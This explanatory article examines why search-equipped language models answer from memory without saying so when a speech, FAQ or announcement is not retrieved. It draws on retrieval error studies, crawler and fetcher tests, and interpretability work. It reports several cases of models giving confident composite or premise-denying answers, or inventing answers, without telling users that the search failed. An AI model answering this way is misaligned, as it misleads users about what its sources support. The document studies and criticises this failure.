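# Why language models with search answer from memory without saying so when a source is hard to find

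## How a model answers from search results and from memory

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which words come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. What a model learned in training about statutes, companies or football results is stored in its numerical weights and is called its memory, or parametric knowledge in papers. A model that works from memory alone, with no other text supplied, answers closed-book. Memory includes nothing later than the training data, contains little about topics that few pages discuss, and doesn't come with citations to its sources.

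In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a search index or document store and gives them to the model before it answers. This usually helps, but the search can miss the one page that holds the answer. The model may then answer anyway from related pages and memory, in the same tone it would use if it had the right page. A silent fallback occurs when the model fills the gap from memory without indicating this in its reply.

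### From question to answer

The model usually rewrites the user's question before sending it to a search engine. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after the first results, for something narrower, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google's version, called query fan-out, turns one question about a weedy lawn into several simultaneous searches on topics such as herbicides and chemical-free removal. Each rewrite can lose a detail. If a question about what an official announced becomes a query containing only the name of a rule, the search will return pages about the rule.

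Search results reach the model as passages, the pieces of documents that a retrieval system stores and returns (papers often call them chunks). The process is easiest to see in systems that companies build to search their own files. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built one to study its mistakes, which they describe in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Their software cuts each document into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. It converts the query in the same way. The system fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's, a second model reorders them by relevance, and the top few go to the language model, which writes the answer.

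Web assistants first choose whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude determines whether a request needs a search, as recent news and announcements do, unlike established facts, mathematics and coding concepts. The service runs the search and returns the results to the model, sometimes over several rounds (one to three searches is typical for a single fact), and the final reply includes citations. The model can still draw on its memory as well as the retrieved passages when writing each sentence, and text with a citation can appear next to text without one.

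Anthropic also notes that a search with no matches returns an empty list and no error. What the model writes next depends on its training and instructions. An empty list is easy to notice, but a search for an obscure page on the open web more often returns a full list of near misses, and the model has to work out from their content that none of them covers what the user asked about.

### Why a rule is easier to find than a speech

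An index is the database that a search engine consults in place of the live web. To build its index, Google uses programs called crawlers to download pages, then analyses them and stores the information. When someone searches, it ranks what it has stored. No central register of web pages exists, so the crawlers find most pages by following links from pages already found. Google does not promise to index every page it processes. It also groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group. A page must be indexed before it can appear in Google's AI answers.

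A statute or a regulator's main rule tends to rank well in search results. It has a stable address and a title full of the words people search for, and law firms, newspapers and other agencies link to it. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists query words in a page's headings and body, and links or references from prominent websites, among its ranking signals. Google also says it generally shows no more than two listings from one site among its top results, so a rule and the report explaining it can fill both places.

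Speeches, FAQ pages and announcements are secondary channels, where a body states or explains its position outside its main documents, and they can be hard to find through search. The British government's publishing guidance, *Speeches*, tells officials to post a speech only if they expect high public interest in everything the speaker said, or if readers need it to follow how a policy is progressing. Otherwise they should write a news article with the main messages. The posted text may be a draft from before the event, or speaking notes. The title must leave out the speaker, date, venue and audience, although most of these appear elsewhere on the page. Not every title follows this rule. One sample speech on GOV.UK's *Document type* page is titled "Josh MacAlister - National Children and Adult Services Conference", which identifies the speaker and the event but gives a search engine no information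 about what he said.

The UK Government Digital Service's *FAQs* (2013), a blog post on why GOV.UK avoids the format, says that FAQ pages repeat existing content and then compete with it in search results. The New Zealand Government's *FAQs — do not use them* says the same and adds that FAQs quickly go out of date.

These published rules suggest that main documents usually rank higher, but none of these pages reports how often a regulator's rulebook outranks its speeches. Some of Google's systems have the opposite effect. They favour fresh pages for topical queries and original material over pages that merely cite it, so a much-reported speech may well rank first on the day it is given. A year later, these systems probably help it less.

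A page is weakly indexed if it is public but missing from the search index, only partly captured by it, or ranked too low to be retrieved. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) showed in *With Argus Eyes* that text can be in an index and still rank too low to be retrieved. They mixed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article with 799 unrelated ones, repeated this for many articles, and used the openings of connected articles as queries. Contriever, a widely used embedding-based retriever, ranked the target paragraph in its top 50 only about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Stronger retrievers did much better. The test used encyclopedia entries and embedding search alone, so the figure does not carry over to speeches on a commercial search engine.

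### An invented example

Suppose a financial regulator issues a rule giving firms a six-month grace period before penalties begin. The rule is well indexed, and law firms have written commentary on it. Later, the regulator's chair says in a speech that the period will be nine months, which is repeated only on an FAQ page. A user asks an assistant what grace period the chair announced. The search returns the rule and the commentary, but not the speech or the FAQ page. The assistant replies that the chair announced six months.

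It could have replied in other ways:

| Outcome | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Sourced answer | The chair announced nine months (with a link to the speech or the FAQ) |
| Abstention | The rule gives six months, but I found no text of the chair's announcement and cannot say what it contained |
| Premise denial | The chair has made no announcement about the grace period |
| Composite answer | The chair announced six months (with a link to the rule) |

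The model could not give a sourced answer from these search results, so it could only abstain, deny the premise or give a composite answer. Abstaining means saying that the available information does not support an answer, though the response can still offer something useful, as the table shows. A premise denial turns "I did not find it" into "it did not happen". A composite answer combines parts of several real facts in a way that no source states. In this case, the chair exists, the announcement was made, and the rule does say six months. A user who follows the link will find the figure there and will probably be satisfied.

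It is hard to tell from outside how much of the composite comes from memory. The figure is in the retrieved rule, but no retrieved page says that the chair announced it. That claim comes from the wording of the question and perhaps from what the model learned in training about this regulator, or about how regulators usually behave. Some evidence suggests that most such filler tends to come from other web pages. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) traced the sources of the answers that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, gave when they researched businesses. When agents could read a company's site well, 78% of the finished text came from that site and 12% from web search. When they could not, the shares were 58% and 25%. Memory supplied 7–10% in both conditions. However, company websites differ from regulators' speeches, and the share of text that comes from memory doesn't measure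 its importance, because a four-word clause from memory can be the part that answers the question.

### When the fallback is right

Falling back on memory is not a mistake in itself. If the chair's speech was in the training data, the model might answer "nine months" after the same failed search and be correct. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that models sometimes answer correctly without sufficient context, which is retrieved text that contains enough information to answer the question. They describe the ideal as a correct answer, or "I don't know" when key information is lacking.

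*ERA* (2026), a method for training models to be honest about what they can support, sorts questions by whether the model holds the answer in memory and whether retrieval found it. If memory has the answer and retrieval failed, the training rewards the correct answer and penalises "I don't know". If neither has it, the model must abstain, and the training penalises even a correct answer as a lucky guess. This seems the right way to treat guesses, but users can't apply it themselves, because "nine months" from a well-founded memory, "nine months" from a guess and "six months" from a composite are all stated equally flatly. The problem is that the model doesn't tell users the search failed, so they have no reason to check.

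A signal could be an abstention or lowered confidence. Researchers differ on what counts as abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, and its grading instructions count "I don't know", expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out a problem with the question as abstention, but not a direct answer without caveats. A grader who followed this wording might accept the premise denial in the table because it challenges the question, even though that reply is as false as the composite for the user with the grace period.

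Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be correct. Stated confidence can be a number or a phrase such as "certainly" or "I believe". *NOVA* (2026), a paper on calibration in RAG, sets the same goal as for closed-book answers but adds that confidence must account for the uncertainty that retrieval introduces. In the example, the model should sound less sure of what the chair announced than of what the rule says, because it has read the rule but not the speech. Because calibration is measured across many answers, a model can do well on average if most questions are easy and still be badly overconfident on the few where the search missed the page.

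### Where the failure sits among known RAG errors

Leung and colleagues sort the errors of RAG systems into sixteen types, grouped by whether they arise in cutting documents into passages, retrieval, re-ranking, or generation (the writing of the answer). One reply can contain several types, and the grace-period case involves more than one. If the speech was in the index but the search did not return it, the first error is missed retrieval. The second is abstention failure, their term for answering incorrectly when the model should have declined. In their example, a model asked how much a company raised in December 2018 denies the premise and answers that the company raised nothing, when the retrieved text merely didn't mention fundraising.

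They distinguish abstention failure from parametric overreliance, in which the model relies on memory instead of the documents. In their example of overreliance, the model is asked for a company's total liabilities. The documents do not give the figure, and the model works out $85 million from general financial knowledge. Abstention failure concerns whether the model should have answered at all, while parametric overreliance concerns where its material came from. A composite answer assembled wholly from retrieved pages would therefore be an abstention failure but not parametric overreliance.

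In the English test set, which covers finance, law and medicine, an automatic classifier labelled 832 wrong answers. It gave 229 of them the main label of missed retrieval, 6 abstention failure and 4 parametric overreliance. The last two may matter more than their low counts indicate, because the classifier first checks whether the model had enough retrieved text to answer. If it did not, the classifier assigns the error to an earlier stage and chooses a label from that stage's list. A reply like "the chair announced six months" would therefore normally count as missed retrieval, whatever the model did afterwards. The questions also concern particular companies and court cases that a model is unlikely to have in memory. In addition, the classifier's labels matched those of human annotators only 40.3% of the time for the type of error and 57.8% for the stage.

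Leung and colleagues tried to reduce errors by splitting documents more carefully and passing more passages to the model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534 and missed retrievals fell to 122, but the number of generation errors stayed about the same.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), whose taxonomy draws on more than 150 papers about academic and industrial systems, attributes 8.1% of failures to models that answer from memory and ignore the retrieved text. That is a much larger share than the handful of cases in Leung and colleagues' data, though the definitions and systems differ. Any such count is probably too low because, as the paper points out, this behaviour is invisible when the remembered answer is correct.

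## How speeches, FAQs and announcements fail to reach the model

Missed retrieval, the most common error in Leung and colleagues' test, covers many different failures. A web page has more chances to drop out than a file in a company's own document store. The assistant has to run a search, a crawler must have had permission to download the page, and software must have extracted its text. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a paper on measuring visibility in AI search, notes that the product may also shorten the list of candidates and pass only part of what remains to the model. Researchers have tested many of these steps, but mostly with news stories, company reports and specially built pages, so we can only infer that their findings apply to speeches and FAQs.

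### Whether the assistant searches at all

On January 3, 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a military raid. When the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it a few hours later, it replied, "That didn't happen." *Wired* considered this expected behaviour, since the model's training data ended in September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). It asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. One repeat is weak evidence, and more coverage was available by then. Still, the old training cutoff can't fully explain the first answer, because the same product answered correctly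 once it searched.

Searching costs money and slows the reply, so platforms automatically predict from the question and its context whether a search is worthwhile. Companies do not disclose how this works, though a Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the Maduro question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it.

Models now search in most cases that call for it. In a measurement by Kale (2026), cited in *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), four models searched on 87.5–93.9% of the questions that needed it. Some older systems searched much less. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) reports on 4,706 queries sent to several AI search systems in September 2025. GPT-4o with search as an optional tool typically cited no links. It answered every question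 about capital cities correctly without searching. It searched more on trending topics, though still less than its rivals, and when the query was "ricky hatton cause of death" it wrongly reported that the boxer was alive.

Models could handle questions about speeches worse than questions about breaking news. Anthropic says Claude searches for announcements but not for established facts, and a question about what an official once said about an old rule seems to fall partly into each category.

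### Which crawlers may read the page

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may visit. AI companies run several crawlers for different purposes, and a site can allow some and block others. OpenAI's GPTBot gathers training data, so blocking it affects what later models can answer from memory. Blocking OAI-SearchBot, which supplies OpenAI's search index, affects what they can find. A third crawler, ChatGPT-User, fetches a page when a user's question requires it.

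Sites block training crawlers more often than crawlers that fetch pages for search or at a user's request. In November 2026, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular sites and retrieved robots.txt from 6,368 of them. Of these, 16.8% blocked GPTBot and 6.7% blocked OAI-SearchBot. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found a smaller gap among the top million sites, where 10.6% blocked GPTBot and 6.5% blocked ChatGPT-User.

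Many news publishers block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), roughly 75% of the sampled publishers had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. The Wall Street Journal has since begun disallowing bots by default (Deck, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, 2026). Official sites look more open in one small survey. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, covered 100 government sites in its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) and found that only 10% mentioned AI crawlers in robots.txt. Crawlers can therefore probably reach a speech on a regulator's own site, but may well be blocked from the newspaper article that quotes it.

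Whether a robots.txt block works depends on the crawler's operator. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up two websites, planted unguessable codes in the pages and asked AI services to fetch the pages and report the codes. They compared the answers with their server logs to determine what each service had requested and what had reached the model. Anthropic's fetcher checked robots.txt before nearly all its page requests. The team saw no such check from OpenAI and none that it could attribute to xAI. OpenAI states that robots.txt rules may not apply to visits a user triggers.

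Google offers a clearer case of a block that works. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google Search, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above the search results) and Gemini. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, among them the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, although the other two systems each retrieved them for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, the setting a site uses to keep its content out of Gemini's training and answers. AI Overviews also cited blocking sites less than ordinary search did, even though Google allows them to use those sites. Grossman and colleagues could not say why. By contrast, a study of 4 million citations by the marketing company BuzzStream found only a weak link between blocking and being cited, according to PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations*.

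Servers also refuse automated visitors independently of robots.txt. In October 2026, Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched 7,293 pages with a simple download program and received a refusal code for 21.5% of them. A commercial assistant may get through more often, since many sites admit the large companies' fetchers by name. A failure can also last longer than its cause. After Chen and colleagues repaired a page that had returned an error, Anthropic's service continued to report it as broken for as long as they tested, up to about 11 hours. An official site that fails under heavy traffic on the morning of an announcement could therefore be missing from some answers for the rest of the day.

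### What the fetcher gets from the page

A web page starts as HTML, a text file that the server sends. A browser may then run scripts, small programs usually written in JavaScript, that add more text. Many FAQ pages display only the questions until the reader clicks, and two such pages can look identical to a person but load their answers in different ways. On some, the answers are already in the HTML and a styling rule hides them. A fetcher that reads the raw HTML should get these answers, because styling affects only what a browser displays. On others, a script inserts the answers after the page loads, so the same fetcher gets only the questions.

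Chen and colleagues tested this by putting codes in plain HTML and in versions where the codes appeared only after a script ran. The fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI returned every code from the plain HTML and none from the scripted versions. They also missed codes in JSON-LD, structured data that sites add for search engines and that can hold a page's questions and answers. JSON-LD is part of the HTML, but it sits inside a script tag, and the fetchers probably discard everything in script tags when they convert a page to plain text.

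The remaining evidence on scripts comes largely from companies with something to sell. In *The rise of the AI crawler*, the web host Vercel found in 2024 that none of the main AI companies' own crawlers ran scripts. A trade site's more recent test, Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Render Your JavaScript when Grounding?*, tried one page on each of 12 assistants. The HTML held a false reference number, which a script replaced with the real one. All seven American assistants reported the false number, while Mistral and four Chinese assistants reported the real one. Only one example involves an FAQ, a shop page that the marketing agency strategist Gaylard (2026) examined in *How AI Crawlers Read Websites and Why Your Content Might Be Hidden*. Without scripts, 31% of the page's readable content remained, and the FAQ answers were gone. Gaylard adds that Google's and Bing's crawlers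 do run scripts. A search engine can therefore index an FAQ answer that the assistant does not see when it opens the page.

When a server delivers a page successfully, it sends the status code 200, which software often takes to mean that the content arrived. By Zhang's automatic labels, 20.9% of the pages sent with this code lacked their main content, though a reviewed sample suggested that the true share is somewhat lower. Many of these pages had menus and a footer with nothing between them, and others were bot checks or error messages. When both a simple download and a full browser got the main content, the download usually lost little, keeping a median of 98.5% of the sentences and figures. Running the scripts in a browser would recover much of what is missing, but a typical page took 19.7 seconds that way and 1.6 seconds as a simple download, which may explain why assistants avoid it.

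Officials often publish speeches and reports as PDFs. All three fetchers in Chen and colleagues' test could read a simple PDF, so the format alone does not make a document unreadable. Real PDFs are messier, with columns, tables and sometimes only a scanned image. OpenAI's fetcher rejected Word files and XML, the format of the news feeds in which many bodies list their announcements. In late 2025, *Study: AI-Optimised Reporting*, from USTP, a university of applied sciences in Austria, analysed more than 2,500 ChatGPT prompts and answers about 20 listed companies. Annual reports in HTML appeared in answers three times as often as those in PDF. ChatGPT used outside sources in 24% of cases when the company used PDF and 7% when it used HTML. In a separate check of about 200 answers, 71% of those based on HTML were correct, compared with 54% of those based on PDF.

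These differences are large, but one of the study's partners was nexxar, an agency for online company reports. Companies that pay for an HTML report may also differ in other ways, such as being better known or having more web pages about them. The study compares two formats of the same kind of document, so it doesn't show how speeches fare compared with rules.

A fetcher that extracts text from HTML can get the words of a recorded speech only if someone has posted a transcript or captions that it can reach. Otherwise, it gets only the video page's title and description. Chen and colleagues did not test video, so it is unclear how often assistants overcome this problem. Long pages can also be cut off. xAI's fetcher downloaded whole pages but used only the first half megabyte, without notifying the user. Few speeches are that long, but a page that collects a year of them might be.

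The text may also be old, because assistants save copies of pages and reuse them, even across users. After Chen and colleagues changed a page, OpenAI's answers began to reflect the new version after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could reflect the old one for a day or more. If a regulator corrects a figure on its FAQ page on the day of an announcement, an assistant may open that page and still read the uncorrected figure.

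### Why one sentence in a long speech ranks badly

Search systems find text in two main ways. Keyword search looks for the words in the query. Embedding search compares meanings, so it can match "grace period" to "extra time to comply", which share no words. Commercial engines combine both methods with signals such as links and how recent a page is. Each method has a different problem with a speech that covers many subjects and spends one sentence on the subject the user asked about.

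BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, gives each document a score for every query word and adds the scores up. Rare words count for more than common ones. With typical settings, the weight for rarity is multiplied by

2.2 × f ÷ (f + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × L)),

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the document and L is the document's length divided by the average length. Suppose a speech is five times the average length and mentions a rule once. The formula gives 2.2 ÷ 5.8, or about 0.38. A law firm's note of average length that mentions the rule six times gets 13.2 ÷ 7.2, or about 1.83, nearly five times as much. The note wins even if the speech contains the answer and the note doesn't.

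Embedding search has a similar weakness, because one matching sentence counts for less in a longer text. Suppose that the sentences in a text are all on unrelated subjects, so that their embeddings are at right angles to each other, and that the embedding of the whole text is their average. If the query matches one sentence exactly, the similarity between the query and a text of n sentences is 1 ÷ √n. For a four-sentence FAQ entry that is 0.5, and for a 100-sentence speech it is 0.1. Real embedding models do not simply average, and sentences in a speech are seldom unrelated, but a single sentence still tends to be harder to match in a longer text. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that embedding-based retrievers favour short documents. This should help an FAQ entry with a page to itself, but it does little for a page of 40 questions if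 the system treats the page as one text.

Splitting a speech into passages reduces this dilution, because the system can then score the relevant paragraph separately. But the split can also separate a paragraph from the words that made it findable, because speakers name a subject once and then refer back to it. The crucial sentence may be "We have listened, and it will now be nine months", with the rule named two paragraphs earlier in a different passage. Neither keyword nor embedding search has much to match in such a sentence, and even if the model received the passage, the text would not make clear what "it" refers to. Longer or overlapping passages preserve more context but bring back some of the dilution. Written rules have less of this problem, since drafters tend to repeat the defined term in each clause.

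Audits of AI search citations disagree on whether official sites are at a disadvantage. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were significantly less likely than ordinary Google Search to cite government and educational institutions. On questions about American politicians, both cited government sites such as congress.gov less often. Huang and colleagues, using 11,000 queries from another set of real searches, found that government and institutional sources made up about 7–9% of citations in AI Overviews, GPT-4o-mini with search and ordinary Google results alike. Some of the difference may be due to method, because Grossman and colleagues compared sources for the same query and adjusted for site traits such as popularity, while Huang and colleagues compared overall shares. Neither group separated a government's speeches from its main documents.

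Whether a page is retrieved also depends more on chance than in ordinary search. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query through Gemini twice, the two runs shared an average of 46% of their combined sources, compared with 78% for Google Search. A page near the ranking cutoff can therefore appear in one answer but not the next.

### Answering from the snippet

Even a speech that ranks well may reach the model only as a snippet, the few lines of text that accompany a search result. Walters and colleagues studied this with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with its normal web search. In 53.6% of the cases where it searched, it opened no page. In one such case, in August 2026, they asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of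 PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

The team then gave the same saved search results to Luna and six set-ups using open-weight models, which anyone can download. The share of cases in which the model opened no page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76% for the much smaller qwen3-8b. Luna's share fell to 9.9%, so how often a model skips opening pages depends on the search tools as well as the model. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened.

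Models may skip the page more often on some kinds of question, so this comparison does not prove that snippets cause the errors, but a smaller experiment makes it more likely. On 50 outdated claims about athletes, gemma-4-31b accepted 14 when it had to find the right page itself, without opening a page in any of those cases. When the researchers put the page into the prompt, it accepted none. The weaker qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt, down from 16. Some of its failures arose inside the model, where readings from successive layers showed the new club ahead at first and the remembered one overtaking it near the end.

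A search snippet seems unlikely to show the answer when the source is a speech, because the speaker is more likely to open by thanking the hosts than by stating the relevant fact. Models got many of the sports questions wrong even though the answer was usually in the first line of the player's Wikipedia page.

### How moderate losses multiply

The whole chain can fail often even if each step rarely fails. The percentages below are invented. Each is the share of cases that pass a step, among those that passed every earlier step, so multiplying them gives the overall pass rate.

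| Step | Main rule | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant searches | 95% | 95% |
| A crawler may read the page and gets through | 97% | 95% |
| The extracted text includes the answer | 97% | 90% |
| The passage keeps the context it needs | 97% | 85% |
| The passage ranks high enough | 95% | 65% |
| The model reads past the snippet | 90% | 80% |
| All of the above | 74% | 36% |

Only one figure in the speech column is below 80%, but the answer reaches the model in 36% of cases. If the speech ranked as well as the rule, that rate would rise to 52%, which would not be enough to close the gap.

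Extra copies help more. If two other pages quote the crucial sentence, and each has the same chances as the speech, independently of the others, then at least one of the three reaches the model often enough once the assistant searches to raise the overall rate to 72%, close to the figure for the rule. In practice, pages with similar wording tend to fail together, so the gain would be smaller. Still, extra copies are probably the main reason assistants do well on widely reported news but easily miss a remark that only the speaker's own institution published. An assistant can also search again with different words, which helps if the first query was the problem but not if no crawler could read the page.

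### The whole chain, tested on BBC news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the complete process in commercial products, using questions about news. It tested six chatbots, versions of Gemini, Grok, Claude and GPT that newer models have since replaced, on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day, a model wrote five-option multiple-choice questions from that day's stories on six BBC services: US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The questions asked for details such as a figure, a place or an exact quote. In total, the chatbots gave 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions.

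The chatbots answered 88.1% of questions correctly on average, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6%. The answer options gave hints, which inflated these scores somewhat. In a one-day comparison, accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 71% without. Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had found a different source on the same topic with different details. Together, these retrieval failures accounted for over 70% of the errors. In only 3.3% did the chatbot have the right source and misread it. All three models agreed on just over half of the cases, so the exact split is uncertain, but the gap between retrieval failures and misreadings is too wide for that to matter much.

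Suzgun and colleagues turned off search for the US & Canada questions to see how much it contributed. Accuracy was 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it. Guessing would give 20%, so the models could often work out a plausible answer even when they had never read about the event.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, against 89–91% for the other services. The models wrote Hindi fluently but often answered from English pages. For example, one BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while the English sources the models found gave 10–12%. Part of the accuracy gap came from BBC Hindi's larger share of local stories. The researchers also sent all their queries from the United States, which may have favoured English results.

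Accuracy is probably lower than these figures for speeches and FAQs, at least those that didn't make the news. Suzgun and colleagues chose the BBC partly because search engines index it well, and they expect lower accuracy on less well-indexed sources. Other outlets also report the same stories as the BBC, while an obscure speech lacks these extra copies. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 hardly ever did, perhaps because the BBC restricts AI crawlers, yet they answered 90.4% and 85.0% of the questions correctly using other outlets.

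In the error analysis, the Hindi failures often involved local administrative matters or statements by people whom the English-language media had barely covered. When models lacked the article that quoted a speaker, they sometimes answered with what was generally known about the subject instead of what the person had said.

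## How a model builds an answer from memory

When the retrieved pages do not contain what a speaker said, the model can still draw on what it learned in training. Its reply depends on how well it remembers the fact, whether the names in the question are familiar, which words are likely to come next, and how it combines memory with the retrieved pages. Researchers have tested these influences separately, mostly in small open-weight models and with questions about athletes, films or encyclopedia facts. None of the experiments below used a speech that a search had failed to find, so applying their results to speeches is an inference.

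### What training leaves behind

Training adjusts a model's weights slightly with each document, so a model tends to learn a fact better when it appears in many documents than when it appears in one. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured this by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when roughly 10 such documents existed and more than 55% when 10,000 did. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the model's lower accuracy on those questions was not simply because they were harder.

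The team tested whether the documents caused the difference by training a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents did cause the difference. Mallen and colleagues reported in 2023 that models also recall facts better when the subject is more popular. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, cites that result to explain why models recognise a name long before they can give reliable facts about it.

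These early results did not show whether a model that fails on a rare fact never stored it or stored it but cannot recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and checking whether it could supply the fact. They tested recall by asking about the fact without the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but a quarter to a third were facts they could not reliably recall when they had to answer immediately. When the models could write out their reasoning first, failures fell to 11–12%.

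Rarity now seems to affect recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) also found that models had stored many facts that they failed to recall. On questions about medical codes, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat its ordinary counterpart by about 24 percentage points. When the researchers told both models to work through the hierarchy of codes before answering, the gap shrank to 7.5 points.

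Current models probably retain at most the gist of a speech posted once on a regulator's site, such as the chair's usual themes. They are more likely to store facts from Wikipedia, because developers are likely to favour it in training and many of its facts also appear elsewhere. Even a stored detail may be hard to recall, depending on the question. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, rewording a question made no significant difference, but reversing it did. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. By analogy, a model might do better when a user asks what the chair announced than when the user asks which official announced nine months.

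In the grace-period example, the old figure has a large advantage because far more pages repeat it. If the speech and the FAQ page appeared after the training data ended, the new figure is not in memory.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Chat models often decline to answer questions about people they have no information on. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to a recognisable concept such as a particular person, and traced how the features strengthen or weaken one another.

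When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. This reply was produced by a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default in any chat. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model stopped apologising and named a sport, seemingly at random.

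Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One signal responded to known names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another to invented ones such as the player Wilson Brown and the film *20 Angry Men*. Strengthening the unknown-name signal made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question. Strengthening the known-name signal reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The unknown-name signal also weakened the parts of the model that fetch facts about a name, so it affects both recall and refusal. The effects on refusal were smaller in the other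 two models.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a stronger version of this effect in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Lowering a familiarity signal in the model raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and raising it cut refusals about unfamiliar names from 73% to zero. Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the twelve models in the study that refused without such adjustments. A familiarity signal seems to produce refusals only if training has connected the two.

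The Polish Bielik models, which Brzezinka examined in the earlier paper, lack that connection almost entirely. Their internal activity separated famous names from invented ones nearly perfectly. Yet in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar divide, with some of the tested models often refusing when they did not recognise a person and others always writing a confident biography.

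A model can also recognise a name without having the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper in his field that other people had written. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. Some of the known-name features were active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan, and the model refused to answer when the team suppressed them strongly enough. The Bielik models made a similar error when they credited the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. Under strict grading, the largest Bielik model described 19 of 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, although some failures were only answers cut off by a length limit.

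As with Karpathy, a model may recognize the name of a large regulator's chair but have no information about the chair's speech. That recognition could suppress the default refusal. Most speeches also have no distinctive title, so a question such as "What grace period did the chair announce?" contains no unfamiliar name to prompt a refusal. Search results about the regulator and its rule might make the topic seem even more familiar.

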